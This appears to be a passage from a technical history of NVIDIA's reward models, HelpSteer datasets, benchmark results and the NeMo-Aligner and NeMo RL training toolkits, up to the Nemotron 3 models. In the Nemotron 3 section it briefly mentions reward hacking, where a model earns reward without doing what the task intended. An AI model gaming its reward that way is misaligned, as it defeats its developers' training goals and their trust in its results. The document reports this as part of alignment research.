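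| The same with ExPO | 94.1 | 85.7 |
| Written justifications | 88.1 | 82.2 |
| Verdict only ("Response 1" or "Response 2") | 90.0 | 80.0 |

The best regression model and the best pure Bradley-Terry model scored within 0.3 points of each other, which is less than the sampling error of roughly half a point on a test of this size. Wang and colleagues concluded that the choice of format matters little as long as the loss uses all the information in the annotations, including the strength of each preference. Training on ratings first and then on preferences worked better than training on either alone.

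The last 0.4 points, which brought the score to 94.1%, came from ExPO, a method that extrapolates from two sets of weights. Wang and colleagues took the change that Bradley-Terry training had made to the regression model and went 1.52 times as far in the same direction. They chose 1.52 after trying nearly 30 values, so some of that gain may be luck.

Regression on helpfulness alone beat regression on all five attributes by only 0.6 points. This fits poorly with the argument about length, since the helpfulness-only model never learned to predict verbosity. It probably didn't need to, because HelpSteer2's ratings had little length bias to correct. The correlation between verbosity and helpfulness was 0.06, down from 0.26 in the first HelpSteer. Correctness had a correlation of 0.94 with helpfulness, so it could add little as a separate target.

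The other attributes have uses beyond overall accuracy. *Steerable Pluralism* (Adams, Hu and colleagues, 2025) turned HelpSteer2 into a test of whether a system can choose responses for a particular user, such as one who wants correct answers in as few words as possible. The dataset has five attributes with five levels each, which allows 3,125 user profiles.

Wang and colleagues trained a model to compare two responses, write a justification like the annotators', and then give its verdict. It did worse than a model trained to give only the verdict. The researchers suspected that a model learns why one response is better more effectively by working it out for itself than by imitating people's explanations. They also warned that 6,600 free-form examples were too few to settle the question.

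### The October 2024 lead

NVIDIA released the model that scored 94.1% as Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward. On 1 October 2024 it ranked first of more than 140 models on RewardBench, 0.3 points ahead of a 27-billion-parameter model from the Chinese developer Skywork. On the Chat-Hard category it scored 85.7%, well behind the Skywork model's 91.4% and slightly behind NVIDIA's 340B model from June. *HelpSteer2* had described Chat-Hard as probably the most relevant category for improving models that are already good.

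Wang and colleagues traced most of the deficit to the labels. Skywork's model led by at most 2.2 points on the Chat-Hard subsets where humans had judged which response was better, but by 10.8 to 19.2 points on those labelled by GPT-4. Its training data also included examples that GPT-4 had judged. This explanation is fairly convincing, though it comes from the competitor with the most to gain. It also means that neither model had a real lead, since the overall gap was within sampling error and Skywork's model was still marginally ahead on every human-labelled subset.

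The NVIDIA model did worse on later tests. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a new version of RewardBench with 1,865 prompts, mostly unpublished messages from real users. In most categories the reward model must pick the one correct response out of four, so random guessing scores 25%. New categories cover factual errors, precise instructions (such as answering without the letter u) and questions with several right answers. Leading models scored about 20 points lower than on the original.

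*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward scored 76.7% on RewardBench 2, while a new Skywork model with 8 billion parameters scored 84.1%. The NVIDIA model averaged 71.6% across seven benchmarks, less than a Skywork model with 1.7 billion parameters (75.2%). These figures come from a competitor, but Malik and colleagues also found 84.1% for the 8-billion-parameter model. They ranked it first and included no NVIDIA models in their list of leading models.

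### What a benchmark score predicts

People mostly use reward models to train language models or select responses, and RewardBench scores turned out to be an uncertain guide to how well they do this. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top reward models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce worse language models.

Malik and colleagues compared RewardBench 2 scores with how well reward models worked in best-of-N sampling and in PPO. In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes several responses and the reward model picks one. They tested 113 reward models this way, with 16 responses per prompt, and the results had a correlation of 0.87 with the benchmark scores. For PPO, they trained the same language model with 17 different reward models. Very weak reward models gave worse results, but those that scored between 49.8% and 68.5% on the benchmark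 all led to about the same quality.

Starting the reward model and the language model from the same model mattered far more. High-scoring reward models often failed to help when they had a different starting model from the language model being trained, even if both descended from the same Llama base. Other benchmarks didn't capture this effect either. NVIDIA had the favourable case, because its reward model and the language model trained with it both started from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. Someone who uses the reward model to train an unrelated model can't count on the same benefit.

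### HelpSteer3: more tasks, more languages

By 2025 NVIDIA had stopped using RewardBench too. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) noted that top scores had passed 95% and that the test contained clues to the correct answers. In the maths problems, for example, correct and incorrect answers used different formatting. They switched to RM-Bench and JudgeBench. RM-Bench pairs a good GPT-4o response with a version containing an inserted error, sometimes just a single changed word. In its Hard portion, the wrong response is also longer or has more headings and bold text than the right one. JudgeBench pairs correct and incorrect answers to difficult questions in knowledge, reasoning, maths and coding.

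Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward, the October 2024 leader, scored 48.0% on the Hard portion of RM-Bench, or 43.1% in a later NVIDIA paper. Both figures are below chance, which means the model usually rated a wrong answer that looked more thorough above the correct one.

HelpSteer3-Preference has 40,476 pairs, more than four times as many as HelpSteer2-Preference. About 46% are general prompts, 22% involve code in 14 programming languages, 20% are in 13 languages other than English, and 12% concern science, engineering or maths. More than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions took part. The science annotators needed a relevant degree, and the code annotators had worked as software engineers. A companion set, HelpSteer3-Feedback, has written comments on nearly the same number of pairs. NVIDIA switched from training its reward models on ratings to training them on preferences with the scaled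 Bradley-Terry loss.

| Reward model | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward (October 2024) | 70.7 | 66.9 |
| HelpSteer3-Preference, English parts | 79.9 | 73.7 |
| HelpSteer3-Preference, multilingual part | 82.4 | 69.4 |
| HelpSteer3-Preference, everything | 78.5 | 68.9 |
| Everything, reasoning before scoring | 82.7 | 75.1 |
| The same, average of 32 attempts | 84.0 | 78.6 |

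Wang and colleagues' headline scores of 82.4% and 73.7% come from two different models, and a conventional model trained on all the data did worse than either. The first two models differed mainly in their sensitivity to length. When the wrong answer was long rather than concise, the English model's accuracy fell from 84.6% to 59.8%, while the multilingual model's fell only from 84.7% to 78.3%.

Despite this advantage, the multilingual model gave worse results when Wang and colleagues used both reward models to train Llama 3.3 70B. On Arena Hard, a set of 500 difficult user prompts, training with the English model led to a score of 87.0 and training with the multilingual one to 69.8. Even the October 2024 model, which scored 12 points lower on RM-Bench, led to 80.7. One possible reason is that each run used prompts from its own reward model's data, so the multilingual run included fewer prompts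 like those in the test. Another is that a language model grades Arena Hard and may favour long, well-formatted answers.

The last two rows of the table are generative reward models, which write a critique of a response before scoring it. Written reasoning improved accuracy here, although it had reduced it in 2024. The 2024 model learned to imitate human explanations, while the new one was trained with reinforcement learning, which rewarded it for reaching the right verdict regardless of the reasoning it used. Training also had to start from a model that could already reason; an attempt with ordinary Llama 3.3 70B failed. Each score takes more than 100 times as much computation, and the averaging multiplies that by 32.

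### Yes-or-no principles

HelpSteer3's preferences still don't record why annotators chose one response over another. In *RLBFF*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recovered the reasons from the written comments and trained reward models on them, an approach they call binary flexible feedback. If an annotator wrote that some code met the user's requirements but lacked comments, a language model turned this into two principles with answers, "follows the user's requirements: yes" and "includes inline comments: no". The researchers used yes-or-no answers instead of a five-point scale because people disagree about what separates a 3 from a 4. HelpSteer2 had dealt with this problem by discarding annotations.

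The language model had to quote the words in the comment that supported each principle, and the filtering kept a principle only if every other annotator of that response had made a similar point. This reduced 1.2 million principles to about 100,000, and merging those with the same meaning left 33,000. Three volunteers checked 126 of the results, and their majority verdict agreed with the extraction for 88.9% of them.

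The reward model receives a prompt, a response and a principle, and the reward is

$$r = \log P(\text{Yes}) - \log P(\text{No})$$

If the model gives Yes a probability of 0.9 and No 0.1, the reward is 2.2. If the two are equally likely, the reward is 0. The score therefore has a meaning by itself, as regression scores did. Users can name the principle they care about when they run the model, which gives the reward model some of the adjustability that SteerLM gave the language model.

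On the same prompts and responses, this model scored 83.6% on RM-Bench and 76.3% on JudgeBench, compared with 78.5% and 68.9% for Bradley-Terry. Some of the gain came from the test set-up, in which Wang and colleagues supplied a suitable principle for each category of question. When they used "accuracy of information" as the principle throughout, the scores fell to 81.9% and 70.9%. Both were still higher than Bradley-Terry's, but the lead on JudgeBench shrank from 7.4 percentage points to 2.0.

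A version that reasons before scoring reached 86.2% on RM-Bench and 81.4% on JudgeBench, and led the JudgeBench leaderboard on 24 September 2025. It was probably not the best model even then, because *Skywork-Reward-V2* had reported 96.0% and 83.4% in July for a model with 8 billion parameters. The reasoning model also did worse than simpler models on PrincipleBench, a test of 487 pairs that NVIDIA built to cover qualities such as clarity and lack of repetition. It scored 83.8%, compared with 91.6% for the quick version and 89.5% for plain Bradley-Terry. Wang and colleagues suspected that reasoning models, which train mostly on maths and code, focus on correctness and neglect other qualities.

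### Reward models in Nemotron 3 and after

NVIDIA nevertheless chose reasoning reward models for its own language models. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) argues that they generalise better than Bradley-Terry models and are harder to exploit. NVIDIA trained Nano's reward model on HelpSteer3, synthetic safety data and part of a public set of 140,000 human preferences from the Arena comparison site. For *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), it used the same mixture to train a reward model built on Alibaba's open model Qwen3-235B. This reward model compares two responses by writing out their strengths and weaknesses, scoring each for helpfulness and then ranking them. NVIDIA also added a bonus for short responses of high enough quality, so it no longer relied on the reward model alone to limit length. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) cites HelpSteer3-Preference and binary flexible feedback.

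Other rewards come from automatic checks or written rubrics. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (November 2026) used such rewards to train NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super on tasks that experts had written for the data company Surge AI. The training raised the model's score on SWE-bench Pro V2, a software engineering test, from 86.9% to 92.1%.

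## 2024 to 2026: NeMo-Aligner, the models it trained and its replacement by NeMo RL

NVIDIA released NeMo-Aligner in 2024 to make alignment training practical for models with tens or hundreds of billions of parameters. The toolkit supports SFT, DPO, SteerLM and PPO. PPO was the hardest to run at this scale, and Shen and colleagues designed most of the toolkit's specialized features for it.

If all four of PPO's models are versions of Llama 3 70B, each model's weights take up about 140 gigabytes, while an NVIDIA H100 GPU has 80 gigabytes of memory. The actor (the language model that writes the responses) and the critic need several times more memory because they are also trained.

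Generating responses is the slowest part. A GPU can process all the tokens of a finished response at once during training, but it has to generate new tokens one at a time. It reads the model's weights from memory again for each one, so it spends more time moving data than calculating. Code written for training therefore generates text very slowly.

### How NeMo-Aligner speeds up PPO

The actor and the frozen reference model have the same architecture, so NeMo-Aligner runs them as one job. It keeps the reference weights in CPU memory and swaps them in to compute the reference probabilities. The critic starts as a copy of the reward model, so those two share a job in the same way.

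The two jobs can run on separate clusters. The actor's job sends responses to the other job for scoring and keeps working while it waits for the results. Shen and colleagues sized the jobs so that scoring a batch took about as long as generating one.

NeMo-Aligner generates text with TensorRT-LLM, NVIDIA's software for running trained models quickly. TensorRT-LLM compiles the model into an optimised program called an engine, which holds its own copy of the weights. PPO changes the weights at every step, and recompiling each time would take too long, so NeMo-Aligner writes the new weights into the existing engine.

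It also rearranges the model between training and generation, which is called resharding. Training divides the 70B model by layer across several servers, which pass their results to one another. Generation needs less memory, so the whole model can fit on one server with eight GPUs, avoiding the slower traffic between servers.

Shen and colleagues removed these features one at a time while training Llama 3 70B on 96 H100s, with 128 responses per step.

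| Set-up | Seconds per step |
|---|---|
| All features | 53.7 |
| Without asynchronous requests | 82.8 |
| Without updating the engine in place | 169.0 |
| Without resharding | 207.6 |
| Without TensorRT-LLM | 372.2 |

Even with every feature on, generation took 35.8 of the 53.7 seconds, and the training itself only 8.5.

With 1,024 responses per step, going from 192 to 768 GPUs made each step 3.35 times as fast. Generation became 4.39 times as fast on four times the hardware, because the larger set-up had enough spare memory to process 16 responses at a time instead of 8. Training became only 2.75 times as fast, because each group of GPUs had less work and spent more of its time waiting for other layers to finish.

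The largest run trained Llama 3.1 405B on 1,008 H100s. Each step took 164.6 seconds, including 140.1 for generation. That is about 22 GPU-minutes per response, compared with 40 GPU-seconds for the 70B model. The 405B model was too big to generate responses on a single server, and its early responses were more than twice as long as the 70B model's.

Shen and colleagues wanted to "vastly improve" on the performance of existing tools such as Hugging Face's TRL and Microsoft's DeepSpeed-Chat, but they reported no timings against them. The 372.2-second figure comes from NVIDIA's own older text-generation code. The sevenfold speed-up therefore measures how much TensorRT-LLM sped up NeMo-Aligner, rather than how the toolkit compared with those tools.

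For people with less hardware, NeMo-Aligner supports LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the model and trains small matrices added to it. In SteerLM training of Llama 2 70B, LoRA reduced the trained parameters from 70 billion to 89 million and the minimum number of 80-gigabyte GPUs from 32 to 8. Each GPU processed examples five times as fast. The LoRA model scored 7.43 on MT-Bench and the fully trained model scored 7.54, a difference within the benchmark's noise.

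### DPO, PPO and SteerLM on one model

In June 2024, *HelpSteer2* compared the three methods on Llama 3 70B. NVIDIA's researchers first fine-tuned the base model on Daring Anteater, a set of 100,000 mostly synthetic conversations. They then applied each method, using the Llama 3 70B reward model they had trained on the HelpSteer2 dataset.

PPO's reward was a weighted sum of the reward model's ratings, with weights of 0.65 for helpfulness, 0.8 for correctness and 0.45 for coherence. Suppose a fluent answer about a drug's side effects contains a mistake and is rated 3 for helpfulness, 2 for correctness and 4 for coherence. Its reward is 1.95 + 1.6 + 1.8 = 5.35. A clumsier but accurate answer rated 3, 4 and 3 gets 1.95 + 3.2 + 1.35 = 6.5, so in this case PPO pushes the model towards accuracy.

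The researchers first ran DPO on 7,221 HelpSteer2 pairs, with the more helpful response as the chosen one. In a second round, called iterative DPO, the model wrote ten responses to each of 20,000 prompts, and the two with the highest and lowest combined rewards became a new pair.

The paper also introduced SteerLM 2.0, which trains the model to write responses that would actually earn the requested ratings. For a prompt x and requested ratings a, Bayes' rule gives the ideal probability of each response y:

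$$P(y \mid a,x) \propto P(a \mid x,y)\,P(y \mid x)$$

The first factor is the probability that y would earn those ratings, which the researchers estimated from the reward model. The second is the probability of y under the SFT model. Nobody can calculate this product for every possible response, so they sampled ten per prompt from the original SteerLM model, Q′, and gave each a weight:

$$w_i = \frac{P(a \mid x,y_i)\,P(y_i \mid x)}{Q'(y_i \mid a,x)}$$

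Dividing by Q′ corrects for Q′ producing some responses more often than others. Training then scales these weights to add up to 1 and compares them with equivalent weights for the current model.

For example, two sampled responses might be equally probable under both the SFT model and Q′. If the reward model gives the first a 60% chance of earning the requested ratings and the second a 20% chance, their target weights are 0.75 and 0.25. The new model starts as a copy of Q′, so its initial weights are 0.5 and 0.5. Training makes the first response more probable and the second less, until the first is three times as probable as the second.

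| Model | MT-Bench | TruthfulQA | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 7.96 | 0.603 | 32.9 | 39.6 |
| DPO | 8.04 | 0.632 | 30.7 | 41.8 |
| Iterative DPO | 8.09 | 0.633 | 29.2 | 42.5 |
| PPO | 8.13 | 0.563 | 33.2 | 39.9 |
| SteerLM | 8.17 | 0.592 | 31.1 | 39.3 |
| SteerLM 2.0, two rounds | 8.28 | 0.591 | 29.9 | 39.1 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct (Meta) | 8.16 | 0.618 | 34.4 | 41.1 |

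AlpacaEval 2.0 is a set of 805 mostly simple requests, scored with a correction for response length. A newer GPT-4 model judged the MT-Bench responses here, so the MT-Bench scores are not comparable with those from 2023.

No method was best on every benchmark, and many of the differences are small. Iterative DPO leads SFT by 2.9 points on Arena Hard, but each score has a margin of error of more than 2 points. SteerLM 2.0 had the best MT-Bench score, but the researchers also used MT-Bench to choose which checkpoints to keep. PPO's drop on TruthfulQA is harder to dismiss. The researchers suspected that the PPO prompts included too few multiple-choice questions, the format TruthfulQA uses.

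The SFT data mattered more than the choice of method. Switching from Open Assistant to Daring Anteater raised the SFT model's MT-Bench score from 6.75 to 7.96, while SteerLM 2.0 added another 0.32. The researchers trained SteerLM 2.0 for only one combination of ratings: 4 for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, and 2 for complexity and verbosity. SteerLM 2.0 was meant to follow requested ratings more closely than the original SteerLM, but the results don't show whether it does so for other combinations.

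### Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Instruct

Four months later, the choice of method made a much larger difference. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, which Meta had already aligned, with DPO, PPO and REINFORCE. For PPO and REINFORCE, they used the reward model that led RewardBench in October 2024.

REINFORCE is an older and simpler reinforcement learning algorithm than PPO. Wang and colleagues' version has no critic. It samples four responses to each prompt and compares each one's reward with the average of the other three. If the rewards are 6, 3, 2 and 1, the first response beats the others' average of 2 by 4 points, so training makes it more probable. The second matches the others' average of 3, so it is neither encouraged nor discouraged.

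| Training | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena Hard | Mean length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Llama 3.1 70B Instruct) | 8.22 | 38.1 | 55.7 | 1,729 |
| Best DPO version | 8.74 | 41.0 | 52.9 | 1,515 |
| PPO | 8.74 | 43.8 | 58.6 | 1,843 |
| REINFORCE | 8.98 | 57.6 | 85.0 | 2,200 |

NVIDIA released the REINFORCE model as Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Instruct. On 1 October 2024, it had the highest score on Arena Hard, 85.0, ahead of GPT-4o (79.3) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (79.2).

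Wang and colleagues suspected that PPO's critic made biased estimates and destabilised training. That may be true of this run, but not of critics in general, since Wei and colleagues later found that PPO usually beat the critic-free GRPO at small batch sizes. REINFORCE also used more computation, at 64 server-hours compared with 50 for PPO and 16 for DPO.

It is doubtful that the model was better than GPT-4o. GPT-4 Turbo judged all three benchmarks, and Wang and colleagues acknowledged that it was generally considered weaker than GPT-4o and might be unable to judge answers at that level well. On tests with fixed answers, the training changed scores little: general knowledge went from 82.2% to 82.4%, school maths from 91.6% to 90.9%, and coding from 80.5% to 83.5%. The training seems to have mostly changed how the model presented its answers. That can still help, as when the models were asked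 how many r's are in "strawberry". The REINFORCE model listed the letters and correctly counted three, while the starting model and the DPO and PPO versions all answered two.

Another experiment showed that training against a weaker reward model can make an already good model worse. PPO with the June reward model lowered the Arena Hard score from 55.7 to 49.3, while PPO with the October one raised it to 58.6.

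### From NeMo-Aligner to NeMo RL

NVIDIA announced on NeMo-Aligner's repository page that it was no longer actively maintaining the toolkit as of 15 May 2025, and recommended switching to NeMo RL. It archived the repository on 19 November 2025, so people can still read and copy the code, but it no longer changes.

NeMo RL keeps the division between training and generation but gives users more choice of software for each. According to NVIDIA's project page, users can train models with PyTorch's own tools or with Megatron, NVIDIA's library for very large models. Generation can run on vLLM or SGLang, two widely used open engines, or on Megatron, which avoids converting the weights between the two stages. Ray, an open-source system for distributing work across machines, replaces NeMo-Aligner's servers. NeMo RL works directly with models in Hugging Face's format, and its introductory example runs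 on one GPU.

NVIDIA also wanted code that was easier to customise. The older NeMo software used PyTorch Lightning's ready-made training loop, which was hard to alter. NeMo RL has its own loop, written directly in PyTorch.

NeMo RL kept SFT, DPO and reward model training. Its main reinforcement learning method is GRPO, with several variants, and it adds distillation and training on tasks with many steps and tool calls. Neither the project page nor NVIDIA's documentation lists SteerLM among the supported methods. A developer could still run attribute-conditioned SFT by writing the ratings into the prompts of an ordinary SFT dataset, but would have to obtain those ratings separately. NeMo RL's examples for DPO and reward models both still use human-annotated data, from HelpSteer3.

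### What the Nemotron 3 models learn from

NVIDIA used NeMo RL to train the Nemotron 3 models, whose recipes use human preferences differently from earlier ones. *Nemotron 3 Nano*, from December 2025, describes SFT, then reinforcement learning on many kinds of task at once, then a separate RLHF stage. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) reports that training on all the tasks together was more stable than training on them one at a time, and less prone to reward hacking, in which a model earns reward without doing what the task was meant to teach.

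In June 2026, *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) added multi-teacher on-policy distillation. NVIDIA trains several copies of a model as specialists, called teachers, and then transfers their skills to a single student. The student writes a response, and the teacher for that subject calculates how probable each token would have been if it had been writing. The training signal for a token is

$$\hat A_t = \log \pi_{teacher}(y_t) - \log \pi_{student}(y_t)$$

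If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the student gives it 0.3, the signal is +0.69 and the token becomes more probable. If the teacher gives it 0.1 and the student 0.4, the signal is −1.39. This method gives separate feedback on every token, whereas a reward model usually gives one score for a whole response.

*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (October 2026) gives the most detail. For Super, a single reinforcement learning stage combines RLHF with tasks whose answers can be checked, such as programming problems with tests. NVIDIA doesn't report the split between the two for that stage, but does for the distillation that follows.

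| Source of the training signal | Prompts, first stage | Prompts, second stage |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment teacher, trained mainly with RLHF | 20% | 30% |
| Teacher for agent tasks | 35% | none |
| Reasoning teacher | 25% | none |
| Teacher for using image tools | 15% | 20% |
| Visual reasoning teacher | none | 20% |
| Video teacher | none | 20% |
| Frozen copy of the student | 5% | 10% |

The first stage used about 15,000 prompts and the second about 41,000. Across both, the alignment teacher handled 27% of the prompts, teachers trained on checkable tasks handled 64%, and the frozen copy, which keeps the student from drifting on other tasks, handled the remaining 9%. Human preferences therefore accounted for roughly a quarter of the distillation by prompts, and probably less by tokens, because chat answers tend to be shorter than coding sessions. No comparable figure exists for post-training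 as a whole. The smaller model, Lightning, had only SFT and reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, with no RLHF stage.

The alignment teacher's training somewhat resembles the early HelpSteer work. Its reward model scores a response on several rubrics and averages the scores, because NVIDIA stopped using a single overall score. However, the rubrics only shape training, and users cannot adjust them afterwards as they could SteerLM's attributes.

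It is unclear how much people liked the result. On NVIDIA's own chat benchmark, judged by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, Super scored 52.7, far above the 34.3 of the much larger Nemotron 3 Ultra. That lead did not show up in human votes on the Arena comparison site. The two models scored about equally after the site adjusted for style, at 1420 and 1426, and Ultra led by 1445 to 1413 without that adjustment. Super's Arena scores were preliminary, and matching a model more than four times its size is a good result.

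### Generation is still the bottleneck

*Reducing Rollout Bottlenecks in Reinforcement Learning with NVIDIA Dynamo* (NVIDIA, 2026), published on 19 November 2026, still described generation as a major constraint on reinforcement learning, though the causes had changed since 2024. Responses in NeMo-Aligner's 70B test averaged 351 tokens, while Nemotron 3.5 Super's reinforcement learning allowed up to 128,000. Each attempt at an agent task could also last two hours.

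One unusually long attempt can now delay a whole training step. Shen and colleagues had built a way to give more work to GPUs that finished early, but it brought no meaningful speed-up with only 128 short responses. Dynamo, NVIDIA's software for distributing generation across many machines, assigns requests based partly on each machine's current load.

Sixteen attempts at the same coding task all begin with the same instructions and files. To avoid repeating work, Dynamo tries to send the attempts to machines that have already processed that text. The machines also need new weights after each update, and a companion tool, ModelExpress, saves time by sending only compressed changes.

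Training can also continue while slow responses finish, but those responses then come from an older version of the model. NVIDIA used this asynchronous approach for most of Super's specialist training and its distillation. The teacher for agent tasks trained on responses at most one update old, and the reasoning teacher on responses at most two updates old. During distillation, NVIDIA also excluded any token whose probability had changed more than fivefold since the student generated it.
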